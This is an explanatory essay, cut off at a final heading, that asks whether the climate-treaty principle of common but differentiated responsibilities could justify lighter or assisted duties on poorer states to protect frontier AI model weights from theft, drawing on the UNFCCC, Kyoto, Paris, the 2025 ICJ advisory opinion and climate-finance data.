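# Common but differentiated responsibilities applied to AI security duties

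## What is the climate principle, and what is a duty to secure AI weights?

Common but differentiated responsibilities is a principle of international environmental law that all states share a duty to protect the global environment, but how much each owes depends on how much it contributed to the damage and how much it can do about it. States wrote the principle into the climate treaties, where richer countries accepted that they should act first and help the others pay. A newer and difficult question is whether the same principle could justify easier terms for poorer states in protecting advanced AI models from theft.

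Suppose an American company keeps one copy of its most capable model in a data center in a rich country and another in a poor country, so that people in that region get quick answers. The rich state has a counterintelligence service that can vet the staff, specialists who test networks for weaknesses, and money for secure hardware. The poor state has little of this and cannot afford to buy it. By the reasoning of the climate treaties, the poor state might owe less protection, since it did not create the model and has less to spend. But a foreign intelligence service that breaks into either data center gets the same model and can do the same harm with it.

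### The principle and its two grounds

The best-known wording comes from the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). According to a later United Nations study, 178 states adopted its 27 principles at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, but the declaration is not a treaty. In Principle 7, the states agreed to cooperate in protecting the Earth's ecosystem, but said they had "common but differentiated responsibilities" because of their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". The developed countries also acknowledged a responsibility of their own because of the pressures their societies place on the global environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command".

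Those reasons are separate grounds, and they can imply different duties for the same state. Under the contribution ground, those who did more of the damage owe more of the repair, while under the capacity ground, those who can do more should do more, regardless of who caused the problem. A poor country that burns a great deal of coal has a large contribution and a small capacity. The opposite can happen with AI. A rich state that has built large data centers but develops no leading models of its own did little to create the hazard and could easily pay to contain it.

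In an earlier United Nations draft of Principle 7, all states shared the responsibility "in accordance with their respective responsibilities and capabilities", so both contribution and capacity applied to every state. In the final text, responsibilities differ because of contribution alone, and capacity appears only where the developed countries describe their own position.

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the climate treaty that states agreed in the same year, restored the reference to capacity. Under Article 3(1), in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, the parties should protect the climate system on the basis of equity and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which lawyers shorten to CBDR-RC. Developed countries "should take the lead". The word "common" matters as much as the rest, because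 CBDR-RC governs how each country takes part and excuses none from doing so. The preamble calls for the widest possible cooperation by all countries. Article 3(1) sets no targets or payments, but other provisions of the climate treaties do.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. The American Society of International Law reported that the judges found that parties to the 2015 Paris Agreement must act with due diligence in taking measures in accordance with CBDR-RC. Due diligence is a duty to make proper efforts to prevent harm, not to guarantee the result. In climate law, then, what counts as a proper effort depends partly on who is making it. Supporters of a lighter security duty for poor states could apply the same reasoning to AI.

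### What a thief gets

Securing AI weights means protecting a file. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, describes a model's weights as the mathematical parameters that allow it to process inputs and generate outputs. Training finds good values for these parameters, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. The trained weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone who gets access to them can copy them like any other data.

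Stealing AI weights differs from most industrial espionage because the thief gets the model itself, as capable as the developer's own copy. Running it requires suitable chips and some software, which are expensive for a large model but cost far less than training one. A spy who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to build a factory and learn to make the alloys.

The thief can also avoid the developer's safeguards. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor for suspicious use, and train their models to refuse dangerous requests. These safeguards work, though imperfectly, while customers reach the model through the developer's own computers. Bengio and colleagues describe what outsiders can do with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Malicious users can train such a model further on harmful examples, remove code that blocks certain uses, or undo the earlier safety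 training. Nobody can recall the copies, and the developer cannot make users install a fix. Bengio and colleagues think stolen weights would carry similar risks, potentially with none of the mitigations that a developer can plan before publishing a model. Closed models are also more capable on average than open-weight ones.

How much the theft of a model adds to the danger depends on what people can already download. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. A stolen model therefore loses much of its special value to a criminal or a hostile state as open-weight models catch up. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft, though attackers had broken into leading AI companies in other ways, including into Microsoft's email. The argument for a security duty thus rests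 on what a theft would make possible.

Companies are responsible for much of the protection, but states need duties too because governments have classified intelligence about attackers that AI developers lack, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that private companies may lack the means to protect their models alone. A treaty could give states two kinds of duty. A *custody duty* would require a host state, meaning one on whose territory a company or agency stores or runs protected weights, to make sure those weights stay protected. A *general duty* would apply to every state, with or without weights, and might include making weight theft a crime or reporting incidents. Many poor countries would owe only the general duties, because no one keeps frontier weights there.

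### Duties set by means and duties set by hazard

Two duties in an apartment building show the contrast that matters for custody. The residents might split the cost of a new roof by income, so that a pensioner pays less than a surgeon. This duty is scaled to means, which works as long as the total covers the roof. But if the pensioner keeps gasoline in the cellar, the house rules require her to store it in a sealed metal can, well away from the boiler. Her income is no reason to relax this rule, because her gasoline is as dangerous as the surgeon's would be. The rule is a *hazard-based duty*, meaning that its strictness depends on how dangerous the thing held is, not on who holds it. If she cannot afford the can, the neighbors can buy it for her, or she can stop keeping gasoline.

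International lawyers have long argued over the same choice. After the American Civil War, the United States sought damages from Britain over the *Alabama*, a Confederate warship built in a British yard. Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily use in their domestic affairs. The United States wanted diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject", which is close to a hazard-based duty, but it added a second measure, the "dignity and strength of the power" that had to exercise it. The arbitrators seem to have preferred the American definition. They worried that the British one would let a government use its weak laws as an excuse when it should have changed them.

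The International Law Commission, a body of jurists that drafts rules for the UN, recounted the case in its 2001 commentary on draft articles about preventing harm across borders from hazardous activities. The commissioners wrote that the required degree of care is proportional to the hazard, and that ultra-hazardous activities demand a much higher standard. A state's economic level is one factor in judging whether it met its duty, and they expected more of a state with a developed economy and strong institutions than of one less well placed. But a state is not exempt from the duty altogether because its income is low, and every government must maintain at least some vigilance and monitoring over hazardous activities on its territory.

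Under the Commission's rule, the hazard determines how much care a state owes, and the state's means affect whether it is judged to have done enough. The commissioners gave no formula for cases where the hazard is extreme and the state is very poor, such as a frontier model in a poor country's data center. Their articles contain no rule about weight security and offer only an analogy for it. The commissioners were thinking mainly of pollution, and one of their examples is the 1986 Sandoz accident, after which Switzerland admitted that it had regulated its chemical industry too loosely to protect the Rhine. The articles are also not a treaty. As of July 2015, the UN's page on them, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, listed no instrument that states had concluded on the basis of the Commission's drafts.

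The Rio Declaration contains both uniform and differentiated duties. In Principle 2, states accepted a responsibility to ensure that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states, with no exception for poor countries. In Principle 7, they accepted common but differentiated responsibilities. A duty to secure AI weights looks much more like the duty in Principle 2, because it concerns something dangerous in one place that can hurt people elsewhere.

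### Four things "differentiated" can mean

People who call for differentiated security duties may have very different arrangements in mind.

One form of differentiation is a lower standard, or *lighter duty*. Principle 11 of the Rio Declaration is a precedent. In it, states agreed that standards in some countries may be inappropriate for others and carry "unwarranted economic and social cost". For weights, a lighter duty might require a poor host to be able to keep out criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. That service could then steal the model for as long as the rule lasted, even if every other copy were better protected.

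A *grace period* gives some states a later deadline for meeting the same final standard. The risk depends on whether a state holds the weights during that period. A state that takes five years to prepare and receives the weights only afterwards exposes nothing by the delay. But if it receives them on the first day, the grace period allows a lower standard of security until the deadline. This may be the worst time to allow it, since a stolen model is most valuable before published models catch up with it.

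Under an *assisted duty*, the poor state keeps the full standard and others pay some or all of the cost. Both grounds of CBDR-RC support this arrangement. The producer states, which are home to the developers of the most capable models and are in practice the United States and China, did most to create the hazard and have the most money and expertise to contain it. These are good reasons for them to pay, but not for thinking that a copy in a poor country needs less protection.

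The last possibility is to lighten the duties around custody, meaning the reports, audits and domestic laws that a treaty might require of every member. A country with no frontier weights could report every three years instead of every year without making any model easier to steal. But some of these duties do affect security, because if a government is slow to report a break-in, other hosts lose time they could have used to fix the same vulnerability.

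Whether CBDR-RC can justify differentiation therefore depends on which of the four is at issue. Someone can consistently want rich states to pay for a poor host state's security and accept fewer reports from its ministries, yet reject any lower standard of protection.

### The state of the law

Duties to secure AI weights are still proposals. As of early December 2026, no binding international treaty requires states to protect model weights. States have only issued political declarations, two of them in November 2026. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reported on the most relevant one, an initiative against the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. Its ten signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All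 but India are high-income countries.

On November 9, the leaders of nine states, including the poorer Sierra Leone, joined nine companies in signing the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on Government.nl. The signatories spoke of a "common responsibility" and held each actor responsible according to its role, so they differentiated by what an actor does rather than by its wealth. They acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards but took on no duty to secure weights. The text gives Sierra Leone neither easier terms nor money.

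All 193 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, promising closer cooperation on AI, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a forum for dialogue. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, described their purpose as assessing evidence and building agreement, which falls short of making rules. According to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, President Trump told the Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That is awkward for any assisted duty, since the United States would be one of the first states asked to pay.

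Other governments want more, and during the same session Finland and Norway led a declaration in which more than 20 countries and the European Union called for binding oversight of frontier models. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested exploring a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" and said that a lasting approach must give every state a stake, including those without advanced models or much money. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) compared the idea to the UN's climate convention, a broad treaty that lays down principles and creates institutions for states to build on. CBDR-RC entered climate law in a treaty of that kind.

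## How do the climate treaties divide obligations between rich and poor states?

CBDR-RC does not specify how much each country must do, so states have settled this in three treaties, using a different method each time. The UNFCCC of 1992 sorted countries into lists and attached duties to each list. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for the industrialized countries and none for the rest. The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the lists and had every country set its own target. All three treaties are still in force, although Kyoto's last targets ran out in 2020.

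### Lists and payments under the UNFCCC

Some duties in the UNFCCC bind every party. In Article 4(1), all parties agreed to compile inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions, carry out national programs against climate change, and report on what they do (United Nations, 1992). The International Court of Justice found in paragraph 203 of its 2025 opinion that producing the inventories and programs is an obligation of result, which a state breaks if it does not achieve the result, however hard it tried.

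The remaining duties depended on two lists. Annex I named 35 countries and the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union. Of these countries, 24 were rich or fairly rich market economies in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and 11 were formerly communist countries, such as Poland and Russia, that were moving to market economies. Annex II named only the 24 OECD members and the Community. Countries on neither list, including both Singapore and Chad, counted as developing.

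Annex I countries had to adopt policies to limit their emissions, with the aim of returning them to 1990 levels. Annex II countries had to do this and also help developing countries pay for their part. The formerly communist countries were only in Annex I, so they had to adopt climate policies but did not have to provide money. They had polluted heavily but were short of money, so the contribution ground of CBDR-RC supported giving them more obligations, while the capacity ground supported giving them fewer. Using two lists let the negotiators take both grounds into account.

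Countries put themselves on the lists, and no one applied set criteria, though the lists roughly matched OECD membership at the time (Rajamani, 2026, *Untangling the Gordian knot*). Lavanya Rajamani, an Oxford professor of international law, was counsel for the Pacific island state of Vanuatu in the 2025 case. Under Article 4(2)(f), an amendment to the lists needed the approval of the country concerned, so a country that grew rich could stay off Annex I for as long as it liked. A similar list in an AI treaty might go out of date faster, since a country can become a host state as soon as one data center opens there.

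In Article 4(3), the Annex II countries promised to pay the "agreed full costs" of the reports that developing countries had to write. For practical measures, such as cleaner power, they promised to pay the "agreed full incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of a measure over what the country would have spent anyway. Suppose a country would have built a coal-fired power station for $400 million, but a cleaner one with the same output costs $500 million. The donors pay the incremental cost of $100 million, and the country pays the other $400 million.

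The word "agreed" in Article 4(3) limits the promise to pay. A developing country has to settle the amount with the international fund that pays it, and the amount depends on a guess about what the country would have built without help. Its government therefore has an incentive to claim it would have built the cheapest and dirtiest alternative. Still, the article is a clear example of an assisted duty.

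In Article 4(7), the parties agreed that how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties" of their promises on finance and technology. They added that economic and social development and ending poverty are the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries. A government that has received too little money can cite this paragraph to explain why it has done too little. In climate policy, the result is some extra emissions. A host state that relied on similar wording in an AI treaty would be leaving a model poorly protected because nobody had paid it to secure the model.

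Poorer countries also got more time to report. Under Article 12(5), an Annex I country owed its first report within six months of joining. Other countries had three years from when they joined or when funding became available. The least developed countries, a group the UN defines and reviews, could report whenever they chose.

### Kyoto's binding targets

At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties confirmed the divide between the two groups, which became known as the Berlin "firewall". Two years later, they built it into the emissions targets of the Kyoto Protocol. Annex B set a separate binding target for each of 37 industrialized and formerly communist states and the European Union, as the International Court of Justice recounts in paragraph 220. Together, the countries that joined had to cut their emissions by an average of 5 percent from 1990 levels over the period 2008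 to 2012.

Japan's figure was 94 percent, so its allowance for the five years was 94 percent of its 1990 emissions, multiplied by five. For every 100 tonnes it emitted in 1990, it could emit 470 tonnes over the period, an average of 94 tonnes a year. It could exceed that average in one year if it made up the difference in another, and it could buy spare allowances from other countries. At the end, anyone with the inventory could check whether Japan had kept within its total. The Court noted in paragraph 221 that a state's failure to meet its target might be a breach of international law.

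The UNFCCC required India, like every other party, to produce emissions inventories and climate programs, but the Kyoto Protocol did not limit India's emissions. The parties also set no date or income level at which a limit would begin to apply. Kyoto therefore exempted India from its central obligation instead of giving it a lighter one.

Climate policy can allow such an exemption because, as the International Court of Justice observed in paragraph 277, the risk comes from the sum of everyone's emissions over time and not from any particular source. If Japan cuts an extra million tonnes, India can emit a million more and the atmosphere is no worse off. The total has to come down, but the treaty's members can divide the cuts in any proportion they accept.

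Some industrialized countries would not accept how Kyoto divided obligations. The US Senate resolved unanimously in 1997 that it would not back a treaty with new commitments for industrialized countries unless developing countries took on commitments in the same period. The United States never joined, and Canada, Japan and Russia later refused targets for the second commitment period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set those targets entered into force on December 31, 2020, the last day of that period.

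### Exceptions before Paris

*Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023), an article in *Environmental Politics*, traces the individual treatment of countries back to the original climate convention, whereas many accounts describe a sudden change in 2015 from two rigid groups to treatment that fits each country. The article accepts that the Paris Agreement changed a great deal, but under Article 4(6) of the convention, the formerly communist countries could already claim "a certain degree of flexibility", including over the year from which to measure their emissions. A country whose factories had closed after 1990 could meet its target more easily if it chose an earlier year with higher emissions.

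Article 4(8) defined its categories even more loosely. The parties promised to consider the special needs of nine kinds of developing country, including small islands, landlocked countries, countries with polluted cities, and countries that depend on selling fossil fuels, but they defined none of them. According to *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime*, a government declared that it belonged to a category, and the others accepted this, often without comment. The paper also notes qualifying phrases throughout the treaty. For example, every country must report its emissions, but only "to the extent its capacities permit".

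When the parties to a treaty recognize the special circumstances of some countries, other countries tend to ask for the same treatment, on that subject or another. Qualifying phrases also invite more claims, because each government judges its own capacity and the others can object only politically. In a custody duty, the words "to the extent its capacities permit" would let each host state decide how well to protect a model that could harm everyone else.

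The treaty text supports the article's argument on reporting, base years and assistance. The old divide between rich and poor states lasted much longer for the duty to cut emissions. China, India and several other developing countries offered voluntary pledges at the Copenhagen conference in 2009, but none of the exceptions gave a developing country a binding target like Japan's.

### What Paris kept and what it left to each country

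Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement requires every party to prepare and maintain a *nationally determined contribution*, a pledge about its own emissions. Each party must submit a new one every five years and take measures at home with the aim of fulfilling it. The International Court of Justice called submitting the pledge an obligation of result (paragraph 235). It treated fulfilling the pledge as a matter of due diligence (paragraphs 252 and 253), so a country that makes its best efforts and falls short has not broken the treaty.

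Countries choose what they pledge, within limits. Under Article 4(3), each new pledge should go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition" as well as CBDR-RC. The Court held in paragraph 249 that the pledges, taken together, must be capable of achieving the agreement's goals, chiefly keeping global warming to 1.5°C. It rejected some governments' argument that the content was entirely up to them.

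No body in the climate system enforces this division of obligations against individual countries. Galvao Ferreira points out in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities* that no mechanism exists to review whether one state's pledge is adequate or fair. Governments have to explain why they consider their own pledges fair and ambitious, but Rajamani finds that the indicators they choose are largely self-serving. The parties' five-yearly review covers only their collective progress. This is a serious drawback in a template for AI security duties, because a host state that set its own level of protection and defended it with its own indicators could leave an AI model exposed without breaking any rule.

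The division into two groups survived in parts of the Paris Agreement. Under Article 4(4), developed countries "should continue taking the lead" by setting absolute targets for their whole economies, which limit total emissions rather than, say, emissions per dollar of output. The parties only encouraged developing countries to move toward such targets over time. Article 9 is stricter, since developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to help developing ones cut emissions and adapt. The agreement has no annex listing the countries in each group. Rajamani explains that the negotiators left this vague on purpose so that each government could decide whether it was developed or developing.

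The Paris Agreement is also vague about the principle. In Article 2(2), the parties agreed to carry out the agreement in a way that reflects equity and common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities (CBDR-RC), "in the light of different national circumstances". The last phrase was new. Developed countries had wanted the principle to take account of present-day wealth, and developing countries had resisted. In 2011 the two sides launched the Paris negotiations without mentioning the principle. The new phrase appeared in a conference decision in 2014, shortly after the United States and China issued a joint statement. China and India could then argue that the phrase changed nothing, while the United States could argue that a country's category would now change as its economy grew.

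The International Court of Justice came closer to the American reading. It wrote in paragraph 226 that the phrase does not change the core of the principle but recognizes that a country's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances.

Article 13 of the Paris Agreement requires every party to report regularly on its progress, but it allows flexibility for developing countries that need it because of limited capacity, and more still for the least developed countries and small island states. Under rules the parties adopted in 2018, each of these countries decides which flexibility it needs. Its government must name the rule it is relaxing, explain what it lacks the capacity to do, and estimate when it will improve. A poor country can therefore submit a less detailed report for some years, but everyone knows what is missing, and all countries are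 working toward the same kind of report. A treaty on weight security could copy this approach for its reports and audits.

### What the Court decided

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The court's advisory opinion is not binding, but people suing their governments over climate policy already use it in national courts.

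In paragraph 148, the judges based CBDR-RC on both contribution and capacity. They wrote that states should share the burdens equitably, taking into account their historical and current emissions, present capabilities, and national circumstances. Some governments had long rejected historical emissions as a ground. Rajamani found the words "historical responsibility" in only one decision of the parties, from 2010. The Mexican presidency of that conference had drafted the text itself and offered it to the parties to accept or reject as a whole.

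In paragraph 150, the judges also replaced the two groups with a range from the least developed states to the most developed. In between are states that have grown richer since 1992 and now emit a great deal. Judge Xue objected in a separate opinion that this middle group would contain 110 countries and that the Court had no credible criteria for it. Rajamani agrees with her about the criteria but comments that no category in the climate treaties has ever had credible ones.

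Under paragraph 151 of the opinion, CBDR-RC guides the interpretation of treaties and customary environmental law (rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law), but it does not create new obligations. In paragraph 160, the judges also refused to treat "polluter pays" as part of the applicable law, because the climate treaties do not mention it and states have not accepted it as a rule between themselves outside a treaty. A poor state therefore cannot demand money under CBDR-RC alone and needs a treaty article that promises it. Poor host states would likewise have a right to help with AI security only if negotiators wrote that right into a treaty.

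The climate treaties promise financial help from developed states to developing ones, and the International Court of Justice confirmed in paragraph 264 of its advisory opinion on climate change that this promise is binding. The judges relied on the word "shall" in Article 9 of the Paris Agreement and read the article as restating the older duty in Article 4(3) of the UNFCCC. The Paris Agreement names no sum, but the court held in paragraph 265 that the amount must be enough for the parties to achieve the agreement's aims, which can be judged by what developed states can afford and what developing states need.

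That leaves a state that is owed help with little it can claim. Matthias Petel complained in *Cooperation Without Justice?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the judges named no amounts, did not assess how much poorer countries need or how large the shortfall is, and did not say whether the money should come as grants or loans. A host state in the same position could have a legal right to help without knowing how many guards or secure servers it was entitled to.

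The judges' treatment of due diligence bears most directly on security. Like the International Law Commission, they made the required care depend on the danger (paragraph 275) and the state's means (paragraphs 290 to 292). They called the standard for climate harm "stringent" in paragraph 138, but held developed states to a more demanding one. They added in paragraph 286 that a technology's cost may be crucial in deciding whether a state should have used it. In paragraph 283, they accepted that a state without the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it may not have failed in its duty, even if it took no proper preventive measures.

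The judges also limited this differentiation. Every state must use "all the means at its disposal", and its obligations grow as it develops. Limited means cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption". Judges Bhandari and Cleveland warned in a joint declaration that differentiation is not a "get-out-of-jail card".

These paragraphs could help a lawyer for a poor host state. By the same reasoning, a state that did everything it could to protect a frontier model might have met its duty even if the model was stolen, but that would not undo the harm from the theft.

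It is less clear whether a state's contribution to a problem also affects its duty to prevent harm under customary law. In paragraph 247, the International Court of Justice included historical emissions in the standard for judging Paris pledges, but its discussion of the customary duty focused on capability. Rajamani considers the omission significant. She asks whether contribution would count only for damage to something everyone shares, such as the atmosphere, or also when one state harms another, and whether it would count for harms other than climate change. The court did not answer these questions. Its opinion therefore offers more support for basing AI duties on capability than on past contribution.

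The table below lists the main devices in the order they appear in this section. The end point is common if every state is supposed to take on the same duty eventually.

| Device | What differs between states | Test | Is the end point common? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC Annex I, Article 4(2) | Duty to adopt policies that limit emissions, aiming at 1990 levels | Place on a list | No; other states could volunteer |
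| UNFCCC Annex II, Article 4(3) | Who pays | Place on a list | Yes, for the Article 4(1) duties that the money supports |
| UNFCCC Article 4(7) | How much poorer states can be expected to do | Whether finance and technology arrive | Yes, but with no date |
| UNFCCC Article 12(5) | Deadline for the first report | Place on a list, or least developed status | Yes, except that the least developed states have no deadline |
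| Kyoto Protocol, Annex B | Binding emission target | Place on a list, with a separate figure for each state | No |
| UNFCCC Article 4(6) | Base year and other details | Transition to a market economy | Partly; the duty is the same, but the starting point may differ |
| Paris pledges, Article 4(2) and 4(3) | Content and ambition of the pledge | Each state's own judgment of its responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances | Only collectively, through the temperature goal |
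| Paris Article 4(4) | Type of target | Developed or developing, with no list | Yes in direction, but with no date |
| Paris Article 9 | Who must provide finance | Developed or developing, with no list | No |
| Paris Article 13 | Detail and timing of reports | Need for flexibility, which each developing state decides for itself | Yes, with extra discretion for the least developed and small island states |
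| Due diligence in the 2025 opinion | How much effort the law expects | Mainly capability and national circumstances | Partly; demands rise with development, but no fixed level applies to all |

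## What did dividing obligations achieve in the climate regime?

Almost every state in the world joined the climate treaties, but global emissions kept rising, and much of the promised money came late or as loans. The lists of rich and poor countries barely changed, even though the countries on them changed a great deal. CBDR-RC may not fully explain these results, because governments had other reasons to join, hold back or leave.

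### Who joined and who left

The climate regime's strongest achievement is its wide membership. The UNFCCC has 198 parties, including the European Union, and Kyoto has 192. The Paris Agreement had 195 until the United States left in January 2026. But joining required little of most parties. A developing country that ratified Kyoto accepted no limit on its emissions and could earn money by selling credits for clean projects.

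Participation was much weaker among the states that had to make costly cuts. The US Senate demanded commitments from developing countries in a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It passed 95 to 0 on July 25, 1997, more than four months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it. In 2001 President George W. Bush told senators that he opposed the protocol because it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy.

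The Byrd-Hagel resolution contained both objections. Even if China had accepted a target, the senators could still have rejected the treaty as too expensive. When Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, its environment minister, Peter Kent, also said both that a treaty without the United States and China could not work and that meeting Canada's target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

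The Paris Agreement largely answered the complaint about China and India, since both had to submit pledges on the same schedule as everyone else. The United States still left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and left again on January 27, 2026. Its withdrawal from the UNFCCC is due to take effect on February 27, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Only UNFCCC members can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a later president would have to bring the country back into both.

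An AI security treaty could have the same problem. It might attract 190 members, most with no frontier weights to protect, and still lack one of the two producer states.

### Emissions under Kyoto

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, compared countries' final emissions with their allowances for Kyoto's first period, 2008 to 2012. On paper, all 36 countries that took part to the end complied. Together they emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their allowances permitted.

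Most of that surplus had little to do with climate policy. Many factories in the former Soviet bloc closed after 1990, the year from which Kyoto measured most targets. Russia's target let it emit as much as in 1990, although its emissions had fallen by roughly a third. Shishlov and colleagues put these spare allowances, which critics called "hot air", at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. The rules for counting forests and other land use contributed another 0.4 billion. Without both, the surplus would have disappeared. The targets were also loose enough that the group would have complied even if the United States and Canada had stayed in and emitted just as much.

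Nine of the 36 countries emitted more than their allowances and bought credits to make up the difference. Japan, one of the nine, was allowed to emit 94 tonnes for every 100 it had emitted in its base year, but emitted about 101.4, by its government's count. It subtracted 3.9 for its forests and 5.9 for credits from abroad, which brought its total to 91.6, within its allowance.

Some credits came from the Clean Development Mechanism, which let a rich country pay for a project in a developing country and count the emissions cut as its own. This was a form of assistance and, like incremental costs, depended on a guess about what would have happened without the money. In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016), a study for the European Commission, Cames and colleagues judged that 85 percent of the projects they covered were unlikely to have delivered extra cuts of the size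 claimed.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, estimated that taking on a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 percent. But they found no reduction in its carbon footprint, which also includes emissions from making the goods it imports. Countries with targets imported more, including from countries without targets. If a steelworks closes in Germany and a Chinese one replaces it, Germany's reported emissions fall with no benefit to the atmosphere. Differentiation itself weakened the result here, because production could move to countries without targets.

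The exemption also covered a larger share of emissions each year. In 1990, the Annex I countries produced about two-thirds of the world's carbon dioxide from burning fuel. By 2023, the countries outside Annex I produced more than half of all greenhouse gas emissions, according to *After Belém, rebuilding Rio* (Lemmet, 2026). China alone accounted for 30 percent, more than the United States, India and the European Union together. The EU, the largest emitter with a target in Kyoto's second period, accounted for 6 percent.

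### Emissions under Paris

The Paris Agreement brought the large developing countries into the system of pledges. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision for the November 2026 climate conference, reports that 163 parties had submitted new pledges by November 9. It credits the agreement with significant progress, noting that some projections before 2015 exceeded 4°C of warming, while full delivery of today's pledges would mean about 2.6°C. That comparison overstates the treaty's effect, because solar panels and batteries also became far cheaper in those years.

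The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) assesses countries' pledges every year. In October 2026 it projected warming of 4.7°F (2.6°C) by 2100 if all countries keep their pledges and 5°F (2.8°C) under current policies, according to KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if all pledges were kept. UNEP attributed the higher projection to the American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. UN officials have conceded that warming will pass 1.5°C and now hope to bring temperatures back down later.

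The pledges are also small. They would cut emissions by about 6 percent by 2035, according to Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026). KSL reported that the world would have to cut its carbon emissions by 18 percent by 2030 and 69 percent by 2040 to return to 1.5°C after overshooting it.

The recent setbacks do not follow the old division between rich and poor countries. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70 percent of the total increase across countries where emissions grew. The other 19 of the 20 largest economies, including China and India, either cut their emissions or slowed their emissions growth.

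### The money

In 2009 developed countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They missed the goal in 2020 and 2021. They first met it in 2022, with $115.9 billion, and then raised $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

Those totals depend heavily on what counts. The OECD adds up governments' own grants and loans, their share of lending by development banks, export credits, and private investment that public money helped to attract. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* lists the shares for each bank. About $71 of every $100 that the World Bank's main lending arm provides for a climate project counts toward the goal, because developing countries are also shareholders in the bank. Loans count at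 face value, even though the borrower must repay them.

Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, tried to match donors' promises to actual payments. Excluding export credits and private investment, they counted $101.6 billion of public money for 2024 but could trace only $60.4 billion as paid. Most of the $41 billion gap arose because donors committed $29.2 billion more than they paid out that year. About half of that difference is money still to come, since projects take years. Another $11.9 billion did not appear in the donors' own project records, so Rivera and colleagues could not trace it.

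The charity Oxfam estimated how much the donors had given up, counting a loan at the market interest rate as zero and a cheaper loan only for its discount. Loans made up 65 percent of public finance in 2024, and Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by around $100 billion* (2026) put the value of the whole effort at $33 billion to $45 billion. This measure is harsh, since even a loan at the market rate can help a country that would struggle to borrow elsewhere. Loans suit a wind farm, which earns the money to repay them, much better than a sea wall. Guards and secure hardware for a data center are more like the sea wall, because they don't directly earn money to repay a loan.

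| Measure of climate finance for 2024 | Billion dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that counts toward the goal | 136.7 | OECD |
| Public money, without export credits | 101.6 | OECD figures, in Rivera and colleagues |
| Public money traced as paid | 60.4 | Rivera and colleagues |
| Value after allowing for loan repayments and overstated climate relevance | 33 to 45 | Oxfam |
| Part of the 136.7 that went to low-income countries | 9.6 | OECD |

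Little of the climate finance reached the poorest countries. Low-income countries received 7 percent of the total in 2024, against 39 percent for lower-middle-income countries, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. They received $9.6 billion, down from $11.1 billion in 2022. Rivera and colleagues found that a single high-speed railway in India accounted for more climate finance than all the off-grid solar power in developing countries. Lenders favor projects that can repay loans, whereas CBDR-RC would direct the money by need.

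The outlook for climate finance is worse. Donors used to pledge several years of funding in advance, and most of those pledges expired in 2025. By November 2026 only five countries had made new ones, and the United Kingdom was the only major donor among them (Gabbatiss, 2026, *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*). The new pledges total $11.7 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. Germany, France and Japan may still announce pledges, but no one expects the United States to. A host state that relied on such pledges to protect AI weights could lose its funding while it still held the weights.

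### Baku, Belém and Antalya

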